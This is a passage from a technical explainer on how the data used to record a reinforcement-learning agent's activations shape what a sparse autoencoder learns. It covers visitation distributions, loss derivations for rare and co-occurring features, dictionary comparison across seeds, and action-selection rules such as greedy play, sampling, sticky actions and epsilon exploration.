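# How rollout data shape the features a sparse autoencoder learns from an agent

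## Sparse autoencoders, agents and the five sources of data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs another network's internal activity by combining a few features at a time from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs in interpretability, the study of what a trained network represents and how that shapes its outputs. Most of this work is on language models, but some is on agents, which are networks that act in an environment, such as game players and robot controllers.

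An SAE learns from recorded activity, so someone has to choose which situations to record. For a language model, the researcher can use text from an existing corpus. Agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), reinforcement learning has no ready-made database of states; the states arise as the agent interacts with its environment. If the agent acts differently, it produces different states, and the SAE learns from different data.

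### States, policies and visits

An agent starts in the bottom-left cell of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the top-right cell. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, and it loses a point if it enters the muddy centre cell. A *state* describes everything about the situation that is relevant to what can happen next. Here the agent's cell is enough, and in many video games the current screen is nearly enough. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a *rollout* is a recorded run of a policy in its environment.

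Suppose a trained policy moves up from the start with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, then follows the edge of the grid to the goal. Every run passes through five cells. Over many runs, the start and the goal each make up 20% of the recorded states. The three cells on the route through the top-left corner make up 18% each, the three on the route through the bottom-right corner make up 2% each, and the mud never appears. These percentages are the policy's *visitation distribution*, or how often each state occurs when a given policy acts in a given environment. If the agent acts greedily, always taking its most probable action, the bottom-right route disappears from the data and the five remaining cells make up 20% each.

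The agent's network may still represent the mud. The agent presumably entered it by accident early in training, and the network may have retained something about how to get out, though no recording of the finished agent would show this.

The same dependence appears in larger environments. *Shift Before You Learn* (2025) replaced uniformly random movement in a maze with a mixture of 80% random actions and 20% behaviour averaged over the best routes to every possible goal. Visits then became concentrated near the middle of the maze, where many of those routes pass, although the maze had not changed.

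*On-policy* data are states that the agent under study reaches when it acts as it does in ordinary use. If its users normally have it sample from its action probabilities, sampled play is on-policy and greedy play departs from it slightly. *Off-policy* data come from a player that acts differently, such as a modified or earlier version of the agent, or a human. An *off-distribution* state, such as the mud, is one that the agent rarely or never reaches in ordinary use.

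### From a recorded state to a dictionary

For example, DuPlessie's *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* studies deep Q-networks (DQNs), agents that estimate how much reward will follow each available action. They play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player collects points in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Each network has fewer than 880,000 parameters, takes a single frame as input and scores nine joystick positions. After training, DuPlessie froze the weights, let each agent play 20,000 more games and collected the activations of the second-to-last layer. Each frame the network processes yields a vector x of 512 numbers, one per neuron.

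Reading those numbers one neuron at a time often reveals little. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction (a particular mixture of neurons) and tolerating some interference between directions. Two papers challenged this view in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one language model have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. SAEs assume superposition and try to recover the separate directions.

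The standard design has two layers. The version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used can be written as

f(x) = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + D f(x) = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The encoder, with weight matrix E and bias c, turns the activation vector x into m non-negative numbers, using ReLU to replace negative values with zero. The decoder multiplies each number fᵢ by a direction dᵢ, a column of the matrix D, and adds the results to a bias b. The output x̂ is the attempted reconstruction of x. Normally m is several times larger than the length of x; in the Ms. Pac-Man case, m is 2,048 and the length of x is 512.

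Both layers learn together, without labels, by minimising the average over the recorded activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the entries of f(x) multiplied by a constant λ chosen by the researcher, so every active unit adds to the loss. The average is taken over the recorded states. For a single unit whose direction has length one, and an activation that lies a distance a along it, the loss is (a − f)² + λf. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2 when a is larger than λ/2, and at zero otherwise. The penalty therefore sets weak responses to zero and reduces stronger ones by λ/2.

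The formula also allows the penalty to fall without the features becoming sparser, because halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each fᵢ in the penalty by the length of its direction, dᵢ. Keeping every direction at length one has the same effect.

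A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty. For each input, it keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. This lets the researcher set the number of active units directly and removes the shrinkage. DuPlessie used this variant with k = 50. Other objectives are possible when the network under study is an agent. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE with an extra output that predicts a game-playing agent's action scores from f(x), which favours codes that keep information relevant to behaviour.

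A *latent* is one hidden unit of the SAE, with its own direction in activation space. The *dictionary* is the full set of directions the SAE has learned. A *feature* is a property of the situation or of the coming action that the agent's network represents, whether or not any latent captures it. The distinction between latents and features matters a great deal for agents, but many papers call both "features", which makes it hard to say that a dictionary lacks a feature.

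Two latents from the Ms. Pac-Man work show the difference. Latent 748 is active on 7.97% of frames, most strongly when the player leaves the bottom-right corner after picking up a power-up, and it makes moves down or to the right less likely. This latent matches a single feature fairly cleanly. Latent 63 is active on 0.56% of frames and responds to two separate situations. In the more common one, it makes moves up and right towards a power-up more likely, and in the other it makes moves right more likely, perhaps to catch a ghost. DuPlessie counts this as a failure of the SAE. A shortage of latents cannot easily explain it, because most of the latents in the dictionary were inactive.

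An idle unit of this kind is a *dead latent*, one that never activates on the data used to check it. Between 70% and 85% of the 2,048 latents were dead over a sample of 2,500 games. Since 50 latents are active on every frame, the remaining 300 to 600 or so are each active on roughly 8% to 16% of frames on average. DuPlessie regards latents active on more than about 10% of inputs as unlikely to be readable, although many of the live ones were well below that level. The count of dead latents also depends on the games in the sample, because a latent that never activates in 2,500 ordinary games might respond to a position that none of them contained.

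### The model from language

This work is modeled on two studies at the AI company Anthropic. In one, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer language model, using activations from 8 billion data points in a layer of 512 neurons, and closely examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents. Their best-known latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words), but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in this way. Another SAE, trained on a second model with a different random starting point, produced a latent whose activity correlated with the original's at 0.91.

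An SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the network does with them, so a latent might reflect a regularity in the data that plays no part in the network's computation. To check whether the network used the Arabic latent, they removed its contribution and found that predictions of Arabic text got worse. They also held the latent at a high value while the model wrote, to see whether the output changed to match. The equivalent for an agent is a *closed-loop test*, in which researchers replace or edit the agent's activations while it acts and measure what it does. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) did this with robot policies in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*.

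Templeton and colleagues then showed the method works on a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the network. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents responded to the same abstract subject in different languages, and some also responded to pictures, although the SAE had trained only on text. A latent can therefore generalize to inputs unlike its training data, at least where the network represents both kinds of input similarly. Dead latents were again a problem. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, they made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. The team said its set of latents was incomplete and that it had no rigorous way to judge whether they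 capture the model's computation faithfully.

There is good evidence that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable directions that affect a network's output. Their success with agents is less certain, and one reason may be the data. Web text varies widely, whereas neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical, which is partly why DuPlessie's agents chose an action only on every fifth frame.

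### Five places to get states

The simplest source is the agent's own play, either greedy or sampled. Situations appear in this data as often as they do in ordinary use, and in the grid the data never include the mud.

Epsilon-random exploration changes the play slightly. At each step, a uniformly random action replaces the agent's choice with probability epsilon. Some runs then enter the mud, and the recording includes what the agent does next. Random play is still unlikely to reach some states, so *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), which presents a set of video-game environments, collects one dataset from random button presses and another from an agent rewarded for finding new screens.

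A replay buffer stores transitions that earlier versions of the agent gathered during training, so it can include mistakes that the finished agent no longer makes. Its contents depend on when it was saved. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) used buffers of up to 10,000 state–action pairs, saved at three points in training on small grid-based tasks.

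Demonstrations are runs by a human or another expert, who may use routes and tactics that the agent never tries. *DemoEvolve* (2026) describes how experts played the card game Balatro through its normal interface while a recorder stored their play in the same format as the agent's own. A shared format lets a researcher feed human play to an agent's network, though that study did not involve SAEs.

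A researcher can generate states without a player having to reach them, by placing the agent directly in the mud, editing a simulator's settings, or having another program produce the situation. However, some generated states may be impossible in the real environment.

The activations come from the same frozen network in every case, and only the states differ. A human demonstration supplies screens for the agent's network to process, but no record of the human's thinking. A replay buffer supplies old states, which the researcher must run through the final network because activations saved from an earlier version would describe that version. A network without memory, like DuPlessie's, produces the same vector for the same frame, whatever the source. A network with memory also needs the preceding steps, and without them a screen can produce an activation that would not occur in play.

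Two SAEs trained on the same network with the same settings can differ only because of the states they learned from or the randomness of training. Randomness alone can have a sizeable effect. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a latent from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others. Any comparison between data sources has to show a larger difference than the one between seeds.

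As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared all five sources, or even several of them, for an agent. DuPlessie trained only on the agents' own games. The robot-policy studies also tend to use a single set of recordings, such as the 500 rollouts in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026). Researchers have compared training sets for SAEs on language models, but there the inputs are text and no action changes the model's next observation of the environment. For agents, much of the argument for one source over another therefore has to come from the loss function.

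## How state frequencies decide what the dictionary contains

The loss in the previous section applies to a single activation vector, and training minimises its average over the recorded states. If v(s) is the fraction of recorded states that are s, the average is

L = Σₛ v(s) · ( ‖x(s) − x̂(s)‖² + λ‖f(x(s))‖₁ )

When the data are rollouts of one policy, v is that policy's visitation distribution. Since the agent's network is frozen, the data source affects the SAE only through the weights v(s). A state with weight zero adds nothing to the loss, however badly the SAE reconstructs it.

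The effects of state frequencies are easy to calculate in a simplified model. Suppose the network gives each feature its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Feature i has strength aᵢ in a fraction pᵢ of the recorded states and is absent from the rest. Every latent's direction has length one, the encoder always finds the activity levels that minimize the loss, and the bias is zero for now. Real features have overlapping directions, and a real encoder is only a linear layer followed by a ReLU, so the results below show which solutions lower the loss but don't predict what any particular dictionary will contain.

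### Rare features

Without a latent for feature i, each state that contains it adds aᵢ² to the loss. With a latent along the feature's direction, the best activity is aᵢ − λ/2, as the previous section showed, and the error and penalty together come to λaᵢ − λ²/4. The difference is (aᵢ − λ/2)². Averaged over all the recorded states, the latent lowers the loss by

pᵢ(aᵢ − λ/2)²

An SAE with m latents does best by covering the m features with the highest values of this expression and dropping the others. A rare feature can rank as high as a common one if it is strong enough: at λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 in 1% of states is worth 0.0090, and a feature of strength 3 in 0.1% of states is worth 0.0087. A feature that never occurs in the data is worth nothing, however strong it is. In the grid, if the network represents both cells equally strongly, a latent for a cell on the bottom-right route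 is worth a ninth as much as one for a cell on the top-left route. A latent for the mud is worth nothing, because the mud never occurs in the data.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) derive the same ordering in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They write the loss as Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss remaining in the states where it occurs. If every feature is either fully present or absent, the best allocation of N latents is one to each of the N most frequent features.

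A common feature that varies continuously can take latents that would otherwise go to rare features. Direction of travel, for example, might trace a circle in activation space. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as they added dozens of latents, each covering a smaller arc. In one simulation where the most frequent feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, because extra latents soon stopped helping when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. The risk may be greater for agents than for text, since position and speed are continuous and matter in almost every frame, but this is conjecture.

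Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept must be to get its own latent. They took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), estimated how often each name occurred in the SAE's training text, and checked whether each dictionary had a latent for it. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. On that pattern, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The model could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction may still carry information about a concept that has no latent of its own, as latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

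Those SAEs were trained on text similar to the language model's training text, so the study could not separate the effects of the two frequencies. For an agent, the two can differ widely, as they may for the mud in the grid.

Two later studies held the language model fixed and varied the SAE's data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on two models that turn text into vectors, using five text distributions. Pairs of dictionaries from different distributions shared 26% to 59% of their latents. Their theory predicts that the shared latents represent features common in both distributions.

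*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on random samples of activations with SAEs trained on samples chosen to lie as far apart as possible. The spread-out samples gave more weight to unusual activations, and for one model the average activation was 19% to 29% longer. SAEs trained on these samples reconstructed ordinary text less well, but in 79% of matched comparisons another language model could describe their latents more accurately. Changing how much weight different activations get in training can therefore improve one measure of a dictionary and worsen another, even with the same network and amount of data.

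### Features that occur together

Take two features with directions u and w, both of strength 1. They occur together in a fraction c of states, and each occurs alone in a fraction r. With a separate latent for each, every occurrence costs λ − λ²/4, so the loss is

separate: (2c + 2r)(λ − λ²/4)

The alternative is one joint latent along (u + w)/√2. When both features are present, their sum has length √2 in that direction and costs √2λ − λ²/4. When only one is present, the joint direction captures half of its squared length and the other half remains as error. The loss is

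joint: c(√2λ − λ²/4) + 2r(½ + λ/√2 − λ²/4)

The joint latent thus pays a smaller penalty when the features coincide and makes a larger error when they do not. Its total loss is lower when

r/c < [(2 − √2)λ − λ²/4] / [1 − (2 − √2)λ]

At λ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.0561/0.9414, or about 0.06. Each feature must then appear with the other in at least 94% of its occurrences. Merging also frees a latent, which a full dictionary can use for the best feature it had left out, so in practice merging can lower the loss even at a higher ratio.

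An agent's policy can easily produce such pairs because it ties situations to actions. Suppose the grid agent's network represents "in one of the two lower cells of the left column" as u and "about to move up" as w. Under greedy play, both are true in 40% of recorded states and neither is ever true alone. One latent reconstructs the pair perfectly, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. Peng and colleagues point out that no method can disentangle two features that always coincide in the data.

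Under the sampled policy from the previous section, u and w coincide in 36% of states. The agent is in the left column but about to move right in 2% of states, and it moves up along the right-hand edge in 4%. These two figures average 3%, so r/c is 3/36, or about 0.083, and two separate latents give a lower loss than one joint latent.

However, the SAE can do better by combining a joint latent with a latent for w. Compared with separate latents, this lowers the loss by 0.020 in the states where the features coincide and raises it by 0.009 in the 2% where u occurs alone. The w latent would look like a detector of upward moves, but it would not activate in the left column, where most upward moves happen.

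This pattern is called *feature absorption*. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found it in every language-model SAE they tested (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). One latent in an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B responds to words that start with S, but not to the word "short". A latent for "short" activates instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that part, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

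Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss when one feature (the child) occurs only alongside another (the parent). Let δ run from 0, for no absorption, to 1, for complete absorption. Reconstruction is perfect throughout, while the penalty from the two latents is proportional to

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that the parent occurs alone. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises. In their proof the child's direction grows longer as it absorbs the parent. Holding its length at one reduces the saving at complete absorption from 1 to 2 − √2, or about 0.59, per joint occurrence, but the penalty still falls all the way.

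In a synthetic test where the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the SAE still showed a weaker form of absorption. This happens because tilting the child's latent slightly towards the parent, by an amount δ, reduces the penalty in proportion to δ but adds error only in proportion to δ². Partial mixing therefore starts well before the 0.06 threshold, which is where a complete merger begins to give a lower loss than separate latents. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, used a different training algorithm on synthetic features and found that recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the critical level predicted by their theory.

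Correlated features can also mix without any sparsity penalty. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two features. The second feature occurred only with the first, in 20% of the states that contained the first. The latent mainly represented the first feature but included about a quarter as much of the second, because a mixture reduces the average reconstruction error. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second.

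This is called *hedging*. It happens when the dictionary is too small to cover both features, and the features need only be correlated. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell sharply as the number of latents rose from 128 to 65,536, but it never reached zero. Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, so changing the size cannot remove both problems. Both depend on which features occur together in the data, which for an agent depends partly on how it acts.

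### Features that never change

The bias b has been zero so far. If training can adjust it and feature i has no latent, the bias converges to the feature's average value, pᵢaᵢ, which lowers the average error from pᵢaᵢ² to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)aᵢ². When a feature is present at the same strength in every recorded state, pᵢ is 1, so the bias reconstructs the feature with zero error and a latent would only add to the penalty.

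*Feature Hedging* reports a synthetic test in which a sparse autoencoder had a single latent for two independent features. The latent tracked one feature. The other, present 20% of the time, had no latent, but the decoder bias learned its direction with magnitude 0.2, equal to the feature's average value.

With a free bias, a latent for a feature of strength a and frequency p lowers the loss by

p(1 − p)(a − λ/(2(1 − p)))²

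for p up to one half. Above one half, a latent that signals the feature's absence does better, and its value comes from swapping p and 1 − p in the formula. A feature present in 99% of states is therefore worth as much to the dictionary as one present in 1%, about 0.009 at λ = 0.1 and a = 1, but its latent would mark the 1% of states without it.

In the grid, "outside the mud" is true in every state that the finished agent reaches. If the network represents this fact, the SAE will store it in the bias, and no feature in the dictionary will represent it. The SAE will then add the same constant when it reconstructs a mud state, where "outside the mud" is false. A researcher who inspects only the latents would miss this, so comparisons of data sources should include the biases.

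### What changes under TopK

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty coefficient λ. A latent for feature i can reduce the expected squared reconstruction error by up to pᵢaᵢ², but it only helps in states where the feature is among the k strongest. A constant feature still goes into the bias, because a latent for it would take up one of the k active latents in every state.

Merging depends on how many places are free. If there are places for both features, separate latents reconstruct them perfectly, and a joint latent helps only if the dictionary has too few latents. If there is only one place for the pair, separate latents lose a whole feature whenever the two occur together, which adds c to the loss. A joint latent loses half a feature whenever one occurs alone, which adds r in total. The joint latent therefore gives the lower loss whenever r < c, a far looser condition than r/c < 0.06.

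*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a test on synthetic data with an average of 11 active features. An SAE with 11 active latents (k = 11) learned the true features exactly. With k = 5, every latent mixed correlated features. With k = 18, some latents were also mixtures, but many were still correct. An agent's busy screens may well involve more features than its quiet ones, so a k chosen on routine play could be too small for data with more crowded states.

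### Whether training reaches the minimum

These results describe the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs with the standard penalty on synthetic data, varying how many features occurred only alongside another. Theory predicts that such pairs will merge, at least when there are only two features. None of the 200 SAEs contained a merged pair or recovered the full set of features.

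The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with 10 to 28 times as many active latents as there were active features, relative to the size of the dictionary. The cosine similarity between a typical feature and its closest latent was only about 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Doubling the training time for one setting barely changed this, and 3,300 further runs with a more common training method produced no mergers or full recoveries.

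The data were more crowded than in the simplified model, with 256 features in 64 dimensions and an average of up to eight active at once. The absorption experiments used four features in 50 dimensions, and the SAEs in them behaved as expected from the loss. An agent like DuPlessie's has 512-dimensional activations and an unknown number of features, so it is hard to say which case it resembles, and the exact threshold of 0.06 should not guide anyone's choice of data.

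The effect of frequency has firmer support because it also appears in large trained networks. In addition to the measurements by Templeton and colleagues, Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the latents in their dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries they trained, the largest of which had 131,072. This is expected if small dictionaries cover the most common features and larger ones add rarer features. Their theory requires a suitable sparsity level and, in its basic form, data where each of any two features sometimes occurs without the other. An agent that always responds to a situation in the same way may not produce such data.

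### Measuring the difference between two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 748 in one dictionary need not correspond to latent 748 in another. Researchers therefore compare dictionaries by matching latents with similar directions. They usually measure similarity by the cosine, which for unit vectors is the dot product dᵢ · d′ⱼ. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.05 of zero, so a value of 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance.

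In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) match latents between two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They run it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. The shared ratio is the number of shared latents divided by the size of the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues use a simpler method. They match each latent to the one with the most similar decoder direction in the other dictionary, and several latents can have the same match. When they checked this against one-to-one matching, the results were almost identical.

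Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely report consistency between runs. They measure it by averaging the similarity of matched latents instead of counting those above a threshold, and they reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs on a language model.

The threshold of 0.7 is poorly suited to detecting mergers, because a joint latent along (u + w)/√2 has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.707, with each of the separate latents and would just pass as a match for either. If one data source merges two features and another separates them, the simpler rule can count both separate latents as shared and miss the difference. One-to-one matching leaves one of them unmatched. A second count at a stricter threshold, such as 0.9, would also reveal the merger.

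Dead latents can distort the ratio too. They receive little or no training signal, so their directions may stay close to where they started. Whether they match across two runs will then depend on whether the runs had the same starting weights, regardless of what either run learned. In the Ms. Pac-Man dictionaries, where most latents were dead, they could largely determine the ratio. The comparison should include only live latents, with their number given alongside the ratio.

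### How much changes with the random seed

The shared ratio can be low even when the data are identical. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. The pairs shared 42% of their latents on the small language model Pythia 160M (about 32,000 latents per SAE) and 30% on Llama 3 8B (131,000 latents per SAE). When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia activations, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so being easy to interpret is not evidence that a latent will appear again in another SAE.

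In their experiments, the ratio fell with more latents and a larger k, and rose with longer training. SAEs with the standard penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the trade-off between stability and explained variance on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. With about 62 latents active per token, the standard SAE had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones. A TopK SAE with 64 active had 52% stable and 10% unstable latents, but it explained 89% of the variance, compared with 83% for the standard SAE. More training reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

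Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did much less damage to the model's predictions. Rare features are the most likely to appear or disappear when the data source changes, but they are also the least likely to reappear when only the seed changes. So if a rare latent appears in one SAE trained on exploratory data and not in one trained on greedy data, that is weak evidence that exploration revealed it.

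A latent with no match in another dictionary may still have its information represented there. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs occupy much the same subspace, meaning the set of directions that can be built by combining a smaller number of basic ones. In a synthetic test with 32 dimensions, they placed 20 of 100 features in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but split up the plane differently each time. Before concluding that a source adds a feature, a researcher should check whether combinations of latents in the other dictionary already cover the feature's direction.

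The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose. For a TopK variant that applies the limit across a batch of inputs, the shared ratio was 2% after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For SAEs with the standard penalty, it rose from 28% to 47% over the same range. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct well while its dictionary is still changing.

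Two of the paper's three example matched pairs have the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights, in which case the low ratios come from the data budget and not from the seed. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, more data will make dictionaries more similar only if the loss has a single best set of directions and training finds it. There is no single best set when features always occur together.

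To compare two sources of agent data fairly, a researcher needs the same number of recorded states from each, the same SAE settings and several seeds per source. The researcher can then calculate the average shared ratio between runs on the same source, W, and between runs on different sources, B. W − B estimates the effect of the data. If W is 42% and B is 40%, the sources have produced much the same dictionary, even though 60% of the latents have no match across sources. The 26% to 59% that Peng and colleagues found across text distributions needs the same caution, because some of the mismatch would probably remain even if the text were identical.

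## Choosing how the agent acts while data are collected

A trained network gives each available action a score or a probability, and a separate rule uses those numbers to choose an action. A researcher can change the rule without changing the network. The agent then reaches different states, which changes the state weights v(s) in the SAE's loss.

If the network has no memory, sampling moves at random changes only which frames the agent visits and how often, because a given frame produces the same activation whichever move follows. Sampling a different move in the left column can itself separate the features "in the left column" and "about to move up" only if the network remembers the chosen move or receives it as an input. Otherwise, random moves can separate the two features only by taking the agent to states where one occurs without the other.

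### Greedy play

Greedy play suits Q-learning agents such as DQNs, which score each action but don't produce action probabilities to sample from. If users also run the agent greedily, the recordings match how it acts in ordinary use.

In a deterministic game, however, greedy play may produce a single trajectory. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that the original Atari console had no source of randomness. In the standard research version of its games, every game began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same outcome, so a greedy agent that saw only the screen would play the same game every time. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie) describes a Ms. Pac-Man agent that averaged 2,227 points with some randomness in its play and scored exactly 2,130 without any.

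Twenty thousand recordings of that deterministic game would be identical. Their average loss would equal the loss on a single recording, so the extra recordings would add nothing. If a ghost happened to be in the top-left corner whenever the player ate a power-up, every recording would repeat that coincidence, and the SAE could not separate the two events.

Randomness in the environment, such as shuffled boards or varied starting positions, prevents the repetition. Greedy play still leaves out any state the agent can reach only through a move it does not prefer.

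### Sampling from the policy's probabilities

Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and A2C, train a network to output action probabilities directly. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) note in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these methods assume a random policy. Training also typically includes a term that discourages the network from putting nearly all the probability on one action. Sampling actions from the network's probabilities during data collection therefore reproduces how the agent behaved while it was learning.

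The way the agent acts during data collection may not match how people use it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, the guide to the widely used software library Stable-Baselines3, advises users of PPO and A2C to try greedy play too, because it often performs better. A reply in the forum thread *Deploying a learned policy under "explore=False / True"*, about another library, recommends sampling for policy-gradient agents because the best policy may itself be random. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who mixes the three moves evenly is hard to beat, but a greedy version would make the same move every time. Whether sampled or greedy recordings count as on-policy therefore depends on how users run the agent.

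Sampling adds moves that the agent considers nearly as good as its favourite. It produces many variations where the agent is undecided and few where the agent is confident. A *temperature* τ changes how strongly the agent favours its preferred action:

pᵢ(τ) = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At temperature τ = 1, the agent samples moves from the policy's own probabilities. Lower temperatures make its play closer to greedy, and higher ones make it closer to uniformly random. If the agent gives its preferred move 94% and three others 2% each, a temperature of 2 raises each of the three to about 10%, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers each to about 0.05%.

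Even a low temperature can change behaviour considerably. *The Latent Bridge* (2026) tested game agents that combine a fast model with a slow one, keeping each agent's trained weights fixed while varying the rule for choosing actions. In Road Runner, one agent averaged 608 points when it played greedily and 17 at a temperature of 0.3. Another agent's average fell from 475 to 142. Each average comes from only 12 short runs, and scores don't measure which states the agents visited, but drops this large suggest that the recordings would differ too.

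A researcher can also sample from a DQN by making each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated future reward and τ is the temperature. The probabilities then depend on the size of the rewards. If two actions have Q-values of 10.0 and 9.9, the agent picks the better one about 52% of the time at τ = 1 and almost always at τ = 0.01, and Q-learning gives no reason to prefer either temperature.

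*Stochastic Policies Deterministic Minds* evaluates 40 PPO agents in eight Atari games, each under eleven action rules that range from deterministic to highly random. Training a separate SAE on the recordings from each rule would directly test how the rule affects the dictionary.

### Sticky actions

With *sticky actions*, the environment sometimes repeats the last action instead of carrying out the agent's new one. Machado and colleagues introduced this option to Atari research because some programs had exploited the games' determinism. One of them, the Brute, records the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one. In Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points, while a DQN averaged 3,501. When the environment repeated the previous action with probability 0.25, the Brute's average fell to 308 and the DQN's to 3,123.

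Sticky actions mainly add late turns and overshoots to the SAE's data. When the agent tries to change direction, it makes at least one extra move in the old direction 25% of the time and at least three about 1.6% of the time. The agent chooses again at every step, so it can react to the delay. But the environment can only repeat an action the agent has already taken, so the agent still can't reach states that require a move it would never choose.

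Sticky actions work with any learning algorithm because they operate between the agent and the game. The resulting data are on-policy if the agent also faces sticky actions in ordinary use; otherwise, sticky actions are an artificial handicap. Machado and colleagues saw lower scores for two ordinary learning methods in only three of 60 games, but *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training such agents, reports that sticky actions typically reduce performance. The stronger of the two agents it compared was still stronger with sticky actions.

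### Epsilon-random exploration

Q-learning agents commonly train with epsilon-random exploration, so collecting data with a low level of this noise resembles their training, even if they play greedily in use. The noise can also add moves that sampling from the agent's policy would almost never produce, because random moves don't depend on how the agent scores them.

Random actions make the data less realistic where a single mistake has serious consequences. In the game Q\*bert, one wrong move can send the player off the edge of a pyramid. Machado and colleagues list this kind of interference as a drawback of uniformly random noise. Many recordings might show falls that the agent would have avoided, followed by the start of a new life.

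Random moves also affect the states that follow them, since the agent may need several moves to recover. With four actions, a quarter of the random moves match the agent's own choice. About 68% of ten-move stretches contain no move that differs from the agent's choice at epsilon 0.05, compared with about 20% at epsilon 0.2. A high epsilon can therefore fill the recordings with recoveries and leave little uninterrupted play.

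### A state three wrong moves away

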